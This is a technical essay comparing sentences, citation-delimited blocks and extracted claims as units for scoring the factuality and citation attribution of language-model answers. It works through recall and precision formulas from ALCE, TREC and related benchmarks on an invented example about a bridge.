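# Sentences, citation-delimited blocks or extracted claims: choosing the unit for evaluating generated text

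## What is scored, and why the text is first cut into units

Language models answer many questions with several paragraphs of prose, and search products built on them add citations to web pages. To measure how far a reader can rely on such an answer, evaluators usually cut it into pieces, called units of evaluation, then judge each one and combine the verdicts into a score. Three units are common: the sentence; the citation-delimited block, which is the text between one citation and the next; and the extracted claim, which a language model takes from the text and rewrites as a short, checkable statement. Each unit works poorly on some kinds of text, and the same answer can get a different score with each.

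### Why one verdict is not enough

Marking a whole answer right or wrong works well enough when the answer is one line, but a long answer usually contains both correct and incorrect information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three systems write short biographies. People then broke each biography into single pieces of information and checked them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about eight sentences and 35 pieces of information, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

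A strict rule that passes a text only if everything in it has support discards most of this information. In an example from Min and colleagues, two biographies both score zero under this rule, although two thirds of the statements in one have support, compared with one in ten in the other.

The rule also penalizes longer answers. Suppose that each statement in an answer has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with five statements is free of error about 90% of the time, and an answer with 35 statements only about half the time ($0.98^{35} \approx 0.49$). Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. A similar effect may be visible in the system card for GPT-5 (2025), where OpenAI scored ChatGPT answers both by claim and by answer. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had nearly the same share of claims with errors (12.7% and 12.9%), but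 o3 had more answers with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The o3 answers also contained more correct claims on average (7.7 against 6.8), so there was more in them to get wrong. Length may not fully explain the difference, since the count by answer covers only major errors and the count by claim includes minor ones.

People can grade a whole text, say from one to five, but they disagree more when they do. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for human evaluation of long summaries, reports less variance between annotators on two datasets when they judged small units than when they rated a summary as a whole. Annotators who judged only some of the units in a summary also did less work, and the result stayed accurate.

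Some evaluations still give a whole answer a single verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a "response-level hallucination rate", which counts whether an answer contains any error, on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. This is arguably the right measure for a reader who will act on an answer without checking it, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know how bad the answer was or where it went wrong.

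### Cut, judge, combine

When the unit is the claim, checking truth usually involves three stages, which *VERISCORE* (2024) lists as decomposition, retrieval and verification. A model splits the text into short claims, a search of Wikipedia or the web finds evidence for each one, and a judge compares the claim with the evidence. OpenAI used a version of this procedure to evaluate GPT-5 on public test questions. The o3 model listed the factual claims in an answer, and other instances of o3 took the claims in batches of ten, browsed the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure. When the evaluator wants to test an answer's citations, the judge reads the cited pages and no search is needed.

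The judge is the person or model that decides whether the evidence supports a unit. Human judges are expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each biography, so they built an automatic version. Models are cheap, but their verdicts are open to dispute. When OpenAI had people reassess claims from ChatGPT conversations that its model had judged, they agreed with the model on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the model tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. That is reassuring about the model, but it casts some doubt on human agreement as a yardstick. Because a quarter of the verdicts were in dispute, a gap of a point or two between systems is somewhat doubtful.

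The last step is to combine the verdicts, most simply as the share of units that pass. This gives every unit equal weight, which Min and colleagues state as an assumption. *LongEval* suggests that giving more weight to the more important units may be a good strategy. The share of passes also doesn't measure what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. To catch omissions, an evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should contain. Evaluators collect the items on this list, called nuggets, in advance from relevant documents.

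### True, or supported by the source

So far "right" has covered two properties, and a statement can have one without the other. Factuality is whether the statement is true, judged against whatever evidence the evaluator can find. Attribution is whether its cited source supports it.

A statement can be supported by its source and still be false, as a case in ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) appears to show. The reporter Justin Elliott was looking into a Texas company, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, whose website described a multinational with more than 850 employees and claimed it had won an industry award. Elliott and colleagues found no trace of the executives they looked up, the phone numbers were dead, and the site's registration led to a firm that sells an AI website builder. They concluded that everything on the site appeared to be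 fictional. A Google search for the award nevertheless produced an AI Overview, a machine-written summary of search results, that listed the company among "recent notable recipients". A statement that the company won the award, with its website as the citation, would pass on attribution because the website says so, but would fail on factuality because, as far as anyone can tell, the claim is false.

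The opposite case is probably more common. Suppose an answer gives revenue growth of 15%, but the cited page gives 15% growth in users and doesn't mention revenue. The citation fails, even though revenue may have grown by 15%. This example comes from *Nomad* (2026), a paper on a system that explores topics and writes reports. The paper lists it under "factuality", although it concerns attribution. Because the field uses these terms loosely, it is safer to compare published scores by the evidence the judge saw than by the name of the metric.

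The presence of a citation is also a poor indicator of whether a sentence is supported. PerplexityAI, one of the three systems in Min and colleagues' study, searched the web and cited its sources. It attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Attribution and factuality are closer in practice than their definitions suggest, because an evaluator who checks truth also has to check it against something. Min and colleagues define their score relative to a knowledge source that users would consider reliable, not as a measure of truth in general. The main difference is that the answer's own citations supply the evidence for attribution, while the evaluator chooses the evidence for factuality and may choose badly. Among 30 PerplexityAI errors that Min and colleagues examined was a statement about a film that had supposedly brought Sajid Nadiadwala various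 awards. The statement matched a passage in Wikipedia, but a table in Wikipedia listed only one award, and the news article cited for the passage did not support it.

### The "According to" test

The basic test for scoring attribution comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether *s* is true, and leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

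The test presupposes that the hearer knows what *s* means, which in running text may have to be worked out from context. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". The reply can't be checked on its own, so the judge first expands it to say that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The judge then compares this statement with the source, a short biography that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The biography never mentions his age at the time, but the statement passes because the judge can calculate it from the dates.

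Rashkin and colleagues split the human task the same way. Annotators first see the output, with any preceding conversation but without the source, and decide whether they can understand it. If they can, they see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the output. The order matters because an annotator who can see the source tends to resolve an unclear pronoun without noticing. Five annotators judge each item, and they can still reasonably differ over how much inference to allow. For example, a source that gives the running times of three films supports a total for "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy only if the annotator knows that those films make up the trilogy.

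Requiring a source to support "all of the information" is a strict standard. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a model for verifying attribution, includes a worked example in which the claim is that a study had 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source reports 500 volunteers from 8. The model marks the first part as supported and the second as not supported, and the overall label is "Not Attributable". A single verdict on one sentence therefore has the same problem as a single verdict on a long answer, on a smaller scale. Rashkin and colleagues accepted this problem for whole outputs, reasoning that one unsupported span makes the whole output unattributable. They were judging mostly brief texts, such as conversational replies and descriptions of tables, and they note that the choice between judging sentences and whole outputs depends on the application.

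Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied the test to answers with citations, using the cited web pages as *P*. They measured citation recall, the share of units that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that help support the unit they are attached to. An evaluator needs both measures. Liu and colleagues point out that a system that cited every page on the Internet after every statement would have high recall and very low precision. An answer with one good citation and ten uncited statements has perfect precision and poor recall.

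The choice of unit can affect both recall and precision. Cutting the text differently changes the number of units, which is the denominator of recall. The number of citations, which is the denominator of precision, stays the same, but the verdict on a citation may change because a citation attached to one short claim has less to support than one attached to three sentences.

### Three ways to cut

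The sentence is the easiest unit to identify, since ordinary software can find most sentence boundaries from punctuation. Liu and colleagues used it, but acknowledged that one sentence may contain several claims and that it is often unclear how much text a citation is meant to support.

A citation-delimited block ends at a citation, regardless of where sentences end. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for search systems, splits text into such blocks and evaluates each one together with the citation or citations at its end.

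A language model extracts claims by rewriting the text as a list of short statements that a judge can understand without the surrounding text. Min and colleagues call these statements atomic facts and limit each to one piece of information. Text that makes no checkable claim should yield no statements. *VERISCORE* gives the example of a sentence that compares a plant pigment to a superhero cape.

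An invented answer about a bridge shows where the cuts fall. The labels s1 to s6 number its sentences, and [A] and [B] are citations.

> (s1) Here is a short history. (s2) The bridge opened in 1932. (s3) It closed for repairs in 1987 and reopened two years later. [A] (s4) Traffic then rose. (s5) By 1995 it carried 40,000 vehicles a day, twice its 1980 load. [B] (s6) That is the outline.

Source A confirms the opening in 1932 and the closure in 1987 but contains nothing about the reopening. Source B confirms everything in s4 and s5.

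| Sentence | Block | Extracted claims |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Block 1, ending at [A] | none |
| s2 | Block 1 | The bridge opened in 1932. |
| s3 | Block 1 | The bridge closed for repairs in 1987. / The bridge reopened in 1989. |
| s4 | Block 2, ending at [B] | Traffic on the bridge rose after it reopened in 1989. |
| s5 | Block 2 | The bridge carried 40,000 vehicles a day by 1995. / The bridge's 1995 load was twice its 1980 load. |
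| s6 | left over, with no citation after it | none |

Cutting the answer into sentences gives six units, two of which (s1 and s6) state no fact about the bridge. Cutting it at citations gives two blocks and a remainder. Extraction gives six claims, but this is only one reasonable list, and another model might well produce a different one. To write this list, the extractor had to work out that "it" is the bridge, that "two years later" means 1989, and that "then" means after the reopening. A mistake in any of these would add a claim that is not in the answer.

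The citations cause a separate difficulty, because source A confirms s2 but its marker comes at the end of s3. Splitting the text into sentences leaves s2 without a citation, while splitting it into blocks makes s2 share one with s1 and s3. The extracted claims have no markers, so the evaluator has to decide which source to assign to each one.

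## Scoring each sentence

Evaluators usually score citations sentence by sentence. They split the answer into sentences, match each one with the citations inside it or directly after it, and judge whether those sources support it. Two papers from 2023 set out the formulas for citation recall and precision that later work still uses. The papers differ in who judges support and in how they treat a citation that supports only part of a sentence.

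### Human judges: the 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues audited four search engines that wrote cited answers in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They sent each engine 1,450 queries and hired 34 annotators. They matched citations to sentences by position alone. In their example, "Blueberries[1], cherries[2], and grapes[3] grow on trees.[4]", all four citations belong to the sentence, including the one after the full stop.

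The annotators first removed the few sentences that state nothing about the outside world. They then applied the "According to" test to each remaining sentence and all of its citations together, with the question and the whole answer in view:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that their citations fully support}}{\text{sentences that state something about the world}}$$

For precision, they judged each citation separately and recorded full, partial or no support:

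$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations in the answer and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their sentence. $T_{ps}$ counts citations that give partial support, but only where a sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does alone. For example, in the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health[1] and lowered cholesterol levels[2]," both citations count toward $T_{ps}$ if each source covers one benefit, because the sentence needs both. If the first source covers both benefits and the second covers only one, the second doesn't count.

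Across the four engines, recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. These figures are out of date, but the differences between the engines show why an evaluator needs more than one number. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and a recall of 58.7%. It also stayed closest to the wording of its sources, and annotators rated its answers the least useful of the four. A system can get good citation scores by copying text that doesn't answer the question.

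### A model as judge: ALCE

Annotators in the audit needed about four minutes per answer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an entailment model, which decides whether one text implies another. With the paper's benchmark, ALCE, researchers can score many systems without paying anyone to read the answers.

Write $\phi(p, h) = 1$ if the model finds that text $p$ implies text $h$, and 0 otherwise. Let $C_i$ be the set of passages that sentence $s_i$ cites, and $\text{concat}(C_i)$ those passages joined into one text. Then

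$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \quad \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1,$$

and 0 otherwise. The recall of the answer is the average over its sentences.

The entailment model answers only yes or no, so it can't report partial support. Gao and colleagues test for irrelevant citations instead. A citation $c_{i,j}$ is irrelevant if both of these hold:

$$\phi(c_{i,j}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}), s_i) = 1.$$

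A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and it is not irrelevant. Recall must be 1 because the irrelevance test means little when even all the citations together don't support the sentence. Precision is the average score over citations.

The two precision rules usually agree, but not always. For a sentence that states two facts, *x* and *y*, the table shows how many citations count under each rule. The last column uses a third, more lenient rule, which Gao and colleagues used when they asked people to check ALCE. Under that rule, a citation counts if it at least partly supports the sentence, provided the sentence passes.

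| What the sources contain | Audit rule | ALCE rule | Rule for ALCE's human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1] *x*; [2] *y* | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| [1] *x* and *y*; [2] *x* | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| [1] *x*; [2] *x*; [3] *y* | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| [1] *x*; [2] neither | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The third row shows a known flaw in ALCE. Sources 1 and 2 contain the same fact, so removing either one doesn't change whether the sentence is supported, and the test marks both as irrelevant. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out this problem and redefines precision to avoid it. The flaw occurs only when a sentence has at least three citations. With two, a citation is marked irrelevant only if the other supports the sentence alone, in which case the other is not marked irrelevant.

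ALCE also computes recall differently. It includes every sentence in the denominator, on the grounds that nearly all of them need a citation, and gives its model each sentence without the rest of the answer.

Gao and colleagues found that ALCE matched human labels on 85.1% of verdicts for recall and 77.6% for precision. Of the citations ALCE flagged as irrelevant, the annotators judged only 66.1% irrelevant. Their more lenient rule probably explains some of the false alarms. ALCE and the annotators ranked the three systems in the same order on both recall and precision, so ALCE seems safer for comparing systems than for deciding which citation a writer should delete.

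### The bridge answer, scored

In the invented bridge answer from the previous section, only s5 passes. Source A supports the closure in s3 but not the reopening, so s3 fails. Neither s2 nor s4 has a citation of its own, so both fail, although A supports s2 and B supports s4. The opening and closing remarks, s1 and s6, fail because they cite nothing. Recall under ALCE is therefore 1 of 6, or 17%. An evaluator who first removed s1 and s6 would get 1 of 4.

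Precision is 1 of 2 under both formulas. Citation B counts, but A doesn't, because the citations in s3 don't support the whole sentence. Three sentences about the bridge fail, two of them only because of where the citation markers are placed.

### Who scores sentences now

Sentence scoring is still common in 2026. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) defines the sentence as the unit for judging support. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In this track, systems retrieve documents and write a cited answer of up to 400 words. Human assessors and an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, both judged the 2025 answers. They largely agreed on how the systems ranked, but agreed less closely on individual questions.

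*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also works sentence by sentence, evaluating deep research systems in which several AI agents search the web and write a long report together. It uses sentences because these systems typically attach citations at that level. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends ALCE's recall and precision to answers that cite multimodal documents, again scoring each sentence. *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes multimodal reports, uses equivalent scores with claims in place of sentences.

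### Judges disagree most about partial support

All of these scores depend on the verdict for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) tested how well human and model judges agree on that verdict, using 45 submissions and 36 topics from the track. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and people trained by NIST. Each judge read a sentence with the first passage it cited and chose full, partial or no support.

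For 22 of the topics, human judges gave 6,742 verdicts without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with the model on 56% of them. For the other 14 topics, they saw the model's label before deciding, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may be due to judges deferring to the label, so 56% is the better measure of independent agreement.

Most of the disagreement involves the middle label. The human judge agreed with GPT-4o about 76% of the time when it chose "no support", about 66% when it chose "full support" and only 33% when it chose "partial support". The published counts imply that roughly five in six disagreements had "partial support" on one side. Some of this is inevitable on a three-level scale, because four of the six possible mismatches involve the middle level, but if all six were equally common, the share would be only two thirds. GPT-4o was also more lenient overall, giving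 "no support" to 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the human judges.

Older automatic judges are also weaker at identifying partial support. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on 12,681 pairs of sentences and citations from the 2023 audit. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the entailment model behind ALCE scored 92.6 at separating full support from none, but 82.3 at separating full from partial support and 73.9 at separating partial support from none.

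The human verdicts are also imperfect. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed pairs afresh. On the pairs from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31% of the time. The original judges had sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, or had perhaps relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, and it confused police with security specialists. One extra judge can't settle who was right, but the result suggests that the model is often not wrong when it disagrees with a human label.

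The track gives each judged citation 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Weighted precision divides the total by the number of judged citations, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences. The bridge answer earns 0.5 for s3 and 1 for s5, so its precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5/6 = 0.25. A half mark is a fairer score for s3 than a plain fail, but half marks make the result depend more on partial support, the label judges agree on least.

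Because the track judges only the first citation, a sentence that needs two sources can earn at most half marks. Even so, the human and GPT-4o scores ranked the submissions similarly (Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement with a maximum of 1, was above 0.79). Many errors in individual verdicts evidently average out over a whole submission.

### Rating the citations with the whole answer in view

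The methods described so far compare a sentence only with the sources it cites. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that this is not enough to judge a citation. A sentence about inertia can pass because a science-fiction script supports it, even though the system also retrieved a physics book. A sentence that follows by arithmetic from earlier ones fails because it has no source, although it doesn't need one. And a model given only the sentence "It establishes the concept of inertia" lacks the context to identify what "It" refers to.

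Their alternative keeps the sentence as the unit but gives the judge the question, the whole answer and every passage the system retrieved. The judge works in three steps:

1. Decide where the sentence comes from: the retrieved passages, the user's question, earlier sentences in the answer, or the model's own knowledge. Only sentences from the retrieved passages go on to the next step.
2. Edit the citations. The judge can delete one that is misleading, substandard or redundant, and can add one for missing evidence, for refinement or for greater credibility.
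3. Rate the sentence's citations from 1 to 5 in the light of those edits.

Human annotators did this for 1,200 answers from four models. They traced 87% of sentences to the retrieved passages, and 62% of their ratings were 5. They agreed almost perfectly on where sentences came from (Krippendorff's α was 0.98, where 1 is perfect) and less on the ratings (0.77). Unlike a simple fail grade, the edits also show what is wrong with a citation. In the automatic version, a missing citation lowers the rating more than a redundant one.

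That version, which uses GPT-4o, correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings of single sentences, compared with 0.41 for ALCE's recall. That gap overstates the benefit of the wider view, because ALCE's entailment model is much older and weaker. A rival recall measure that also used GPT-4o reached 0.61. The human annotators also followed the same guidelines that Xu and colleagues gave their model, which favors their method. I read the remaining gap as a modest gain.

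The method also needs every passage the system retrieved, and commercial search engines usually show only the ones they cite.

### What the sentence unit offers

Text is easy to split into sentences, and the same software produces the same split every time. Liu and colleagues chose sentences as their unit for "simplicity and reproducibility", and noted that linguistics offers no clear definition of a claim.

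Sentence splitting is this dependable only if the evaluator does it. TREC participants submit answers they have already split, and one "answer sentence" that Thakur and colleagues print contains two sentences, the first about Taylor Swift's breakup with Jake Gyllenhaal and the second about Joe Jonas. The human judge rated the pair as fully supported, while GPT-4o rated it as partially supported. Lists need their own rule. The answers in one of ALCE's three datasets are lists of names, and Gao and colleagues treat each name as a unit.

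A failed sentence is also easy to find because it appears in the answer exactly as the judge read it. Hirsch and colleagues use this to trace errors to the agent that introduced them. For each failed sentence in a report, they look for supporting text in what the last agent received, then in what earlier agents received. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of these were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes. Two simple changes based on such findings raised citation recall by 5%. The labels matched human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences, but a developer can check any label by reading one sentence.

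### When one sentence contains two claims

Liu and colleagues give "Cups can be made of glass[1] or plastic[2]" as an example of a sentence that is too large for one verdict. If source 1 confirms glass and source 2 is irrelevant, the sentence fails and precision is 0 of 2 under both 2023 formulas, even though the first citation correctly supports "glass".

The opposite error is also possible. If the system swaps the two citations, a reader checking the claim about glass will land on a page about plastic, but the scores stay perfect because both formulas pool a sentence's citations regardless of position.

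*ALiiCE* (2024), a method for scoring citations inside sentences, describes a related case in which one citation supports a whole sentence and a second supports only the claim next to it. ALCE marks the second as redundant, although it is a reasonable citation for that claim. Entailment models can also fail outright on such sentences. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a human judge found partial support in the source for "Love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership", but ALCE's entailment model gave the sentence a score of 0.0004.

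One response is to have systems cite parts of sentences, as human writers often do. *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations* (Cao and Wang, 2024) found such citations in 85% of a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia articles, and more often in popular ones. When asked to write paragraphs in this style, GPT-4 produced about one such citation for every four or five sentences, and GPT-3.5 fewer than one for every ten. Training two smaller models on 4,000 examples made these citations more frequent, but didn't reliably make them more accurate. These are old models, and current ones may well do better without special training.

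Finer citations are harder to evaluate because someone has to decide which words each one covers. Cao and Wang broke the text into single facts and matched them to citations with rules of thumb, which loses the ease and repeatability of splitting by sentence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, avoids the guesswork by having the system under test wrap the text each citation is meant to cover in tags that name the source. A model then grades the support as 1, 0.5 or 0. This works only if the system writes the tags, so it suits developers who train their own models better than auditors of someone else's.

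## Sentences that make no checkable claim

Two of the six sentences in the bridge answer, "Here is a short history" and "That is the outline", state nothing about the bridge. No source could support them, and they don't need one, but counting them as failures lowers the answer's recall from 1 of 4 to 1 of 6.

Introductions, transitions and closing remarks are the obvious examples of sentences that make no checkable claim. Common knowledge is another, and *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* gives the example "Humans can walk but cannot fly". An opinion can't be checked against a source. A summary of earlier text states facts, but the answer has already cited sources for them.

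Such sentences can take up much of a long report. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for systems that search the web and write reports, includes a machine-written answer to the question "Why Have Used Car Prices Increased?" None of the five sentences in the answer's introduction or the seven in its conclusion has a citation. One says only that understanding the increase is "crucial for consumers, dealers, and policymakers alike".

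The effect on the score is easy to calculate. Let $r$ be the share of claim sentences that their citations support, and let $f$ be the share of all sentences that make no claim and have no citation. An evaluator can count the second group as failures, leave them out, or count them as passes:

$$\text{fail: } r(1-f) \qquad \text{leave out: } r \qquad \text{pass: } r(1-f) + f$$

If $r$ is 80% and a quarter of the sentences make no claim, the three scores are 60%, 80% and 85%. When the sentences without claims count as failures, even an answer with perfect citations scores only 75%.

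How the evaluator treats sentences that make no checkable claim can also change which system wins. Suppose these are $f = 10\%$ of system A's sentences and $f = 40\%$ of system B's, and that the pass rate among the remaining sentences is $r = 80\%$ for A and $r = 75\%$ for B. A is better at citing its claims, and it wins by 80% to 75% if the evaluator excludes the sentences without checkable claims. If the evaluator counts them as passes, B wins by 85% to 82%.

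### Penalizing or dropping every uncited sentence

ALCE uses the simplest rule, which scores every uncited sentence as zero. Nobody has to decide which sentences need a citation, so two evaluators scoring the same answer will always have the same denominator.

*DeepResearchGym* lowers citation recall for uncited claims, but it doesn't penalize every uncited sentence. A model extracts the claims from a report, under instructions to leave out "general summaries, personal opinions, or meta-commentary". Recall is the share of these claims that have at least one citation, whether or not the source supports them. Support affects only precision, which is the average support score of the cited claims. In the bridge answer, four of the six extracted claims come from a sentence with a citation, so recall would be 4 of 6, and precision 3 of 4. This recall can't be compared with ALCE's, which requires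 the source to support the sentence.

The opposite rule drops every uncited sentence. *Attribution Gradients* (2025), which presents a tool for examining the sources behind AI answers, prompts a model to extract claims only from sentences with explicit citation markers. The rule suits that tool but is a bad way to measure recall, because an answer with one good citation and fifty uncited claims would get a perfect recall score.

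Ning and colleagues found that Perplexity's deep research system and OpenAI's gpt4-search-preview had similar precision, 55.7% and 57.7%. But Perplexity's system attached a citation to 99.2% of its claims, and OpenAI's to only 56.1%. An evaluator who looked only at cited claims would rate the two about equally and miss that OpenAI's system left almost half its claims without a source.

### Three rules for exempting sentences

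Between these extremes, an evaluator exempts some uncited sentences and penalizes the rest. Three papers from 2024 do this in different ways.

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2024) tests models that answer questions about long documents. For each uncited sentence, GPT-4o uses the question and the whole answer to check whether the sentence is an opening, a transition, or a summary or piece of reasoning based on earlier text. If it is, the sentence gets a citation recall of 1 and is included in the average. Otherwise it gets 0.

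The prompt at this step doesn't include the document or tell GPT-4o to check whether a summary is accurate. One answer printed in *LongCite* summarizes a US government report on aid to the Palestinians. The answer's last passage has no citation and says that the US aid agency "generally followed proper procedures". Earlier sentences in the answer mention required vetting and audits that found no problems, but none states that conclusion. If GPT-4o classes the passage as a summary, the passage still gets full marks.

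*On the Capacity of Citation Generation* uses the retrieved passages, rather than the type of sentence, to decide whether to score an uncited sentence. An entailment model checks whether all the retrieved passages, taken together, support the sentence. If they don't, the sentence "will not be included in the final average". If they do, the sentence counts as 0 in the average, because the system could have cited something.

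This rule removes greetings and transitions without anyone having to define them, but it has two odd consequences. If the bridge answer also included an uncited claim that the bridge cost ten million dollars, and no retrieved passage supported it, the rule would drop the sentence and the system would not be penalized for inventing it. Yet s2, which source A supports, would still count as a failure. A summary of cited text also tends to fail, because the passages that support the original sentences usually support the summary too. The exemption that Xu and colleagues give to statements from the model's own knowledge can similarly let inventions go unpenalized.

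In practice, the rule raised recall by only 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points on two sets of questions, with seven models prompted with examples and six of them also fine-tuned. Since the rule changes only the denominator, these increases imply that it dropped about 1% to 8% of sentences. ALCE's assumption that nearly every sentence needs a citation was therefore probably close to correct for those answers, although the rule would have missed most summaries.

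*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework in which an assessor decides whether each uncited sentence needs a citation. Introductions, background that repeats the request, and summaries of cited sentences don't need one, and the evaluator scores the report "as if the identified sentences were not present". An uncited claim that needs a citation counts as a failure the first time it appears, but not when the report repeats it. A sentence saying that some information doesn't exist often has nothing to cite, so it passes only if the assessor has listed that absence in advance as something the report should mention.

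The framework also leaves out sentences that have a sound citation but give information nobody asked for. The resulting score, called precision, measures the share of sentences that are properly cited, so it is closer to what other papers call citation recall.

The paper's example is a 16-sentence report on how *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each became the highest-grossing film. Seven sentences have citations, and the paper finds no fault with them. The framework excludes eleven sentences, nine because they have no citations and two because they are irrelevant. The other five all pass, so the report scores 100%. Under ALCE, it would score at most 7 of 16, or 44%.

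Assessors could disagree even about this example. The fifth sentence says, without a citation, that one strategy was to re-release *Avengers: Endgame* with additional content. Mayfield and colleagues leave it out of the count, apparently as a repeated claim, but no earlier sentence mentions a re-release. A strict assessor would count it as a failure, lowering the score to 5 of 6, or 83%.

The table applies the main options to the bridge answer. Each sentence either passes or fails, so s3, which source A only partly supports, fails under every rule.

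| Treatment of uncited sentences | s1 and s6 (no claim) | s2 and s4 (claims) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail all of them | fail | fail | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Drop all of them | left out | left out | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Drop those that need no citation | left out | fail | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Pass those that need no citation | pass | fail | 3 of 6 (50%) |

If the system retrieved only sources A and B and the requester wanted the traffic figures in s5, the rules in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation* and Mayfield and colleagues' framework both give a score of 1 out of 4. *LongCite* passes s1 and s6 and would give s3 half a mark for partial support, for a score of 3.5 out of 6, or 58%.

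### How well models find the sentences that need checking

Any rule that exempts some sentences depends on a person or model correctly identifying them. *LongCite* reports 75% accuracy against human labels across all of GPT-4o's recall verdicts, but doesn't separately report how accurately GPT-4o identifies exempt sentences.

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the filter directly. In its benchmark, models answer questions about videos, explain their reasoning and cite the moments that support each claim. A sentence needs a citation if it describes something a viewer could see or hear, including the absence of an object. Reasoning steps ("Therefore, Option A is correct"), general knowledge ("Cars are vehicles") and chitchat ("I hope this helps") do not need citations.

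The table gives each model's best balanced accuracy from three styles of prompt, for whole sentences and for the atomic facts annotators had broken them into. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the filter keeps sentences that need checking and how often it removes the others, so a filter that kept everything would score 50%.

| Model | Sentences | Atomic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 84.2% | 81.7% |
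| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.1% | 78.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 80.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 79.8% | 73.8% |

Gemini-3-Pro scored 80.8% on atomic facts with the prompt that worked best on sentences. Accuracy was higher on sentences in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt, by about five points on average. Wan and colleagues call accuracy at the two levels "highly comparable" and chose sentences for their own metric mainly because breaking every sentence into facts first costs much more. They still break up the sentences that pass the filter and have citations.

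These figures are less precise than they look because only 37 of the roughly 600 sentences the annotators examined made no claim that needed checking. Accuracy on those 37 makes up half of the balanced accuracy for sentences, so misclassifying one of them lowers the score by more than a point. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty is about six points either way, so the test doesn't show which of the top models makes the best filter.

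The full method also estimates coverage, the share of sentences needing a citation that have one. Its estimates correlate at 0.97 with coverage based on human labels, which suggests that the filter's errors on individual sentences mostly average out. But only about 6% of sentences needed removing, so a filter that removed nothing might have done nearly as well. Answers with more connecting prose would be a harder test.

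Scoring claims instead of sentences doesn't remove the need for a filter. Wan and colleagues point out that *Seeing Through the MiRAGE*, which scores the claims in a sentence separately, treats every claim as something a source could support. A reasoning step can be rewritten as a short claim as easily as a fact can, and it then counts as a failure if it has no citation.

Human judgment is less reliable for deciding whether a fact needs checking than for deciding whether the cited evidence supports it. Wan and colleagues' annotators agreed 73.7% of the time on the first question and 86.1% on the second. Most of the disagreements about what needed checking arose because one annotator missed a subtle claim, so the researchers kept any fact that at least one annotator had marked, including 216 that a stricter rule would have discarded. Agreement may also depend on how the question is worded,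 since Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly when asked where a sentence came from.

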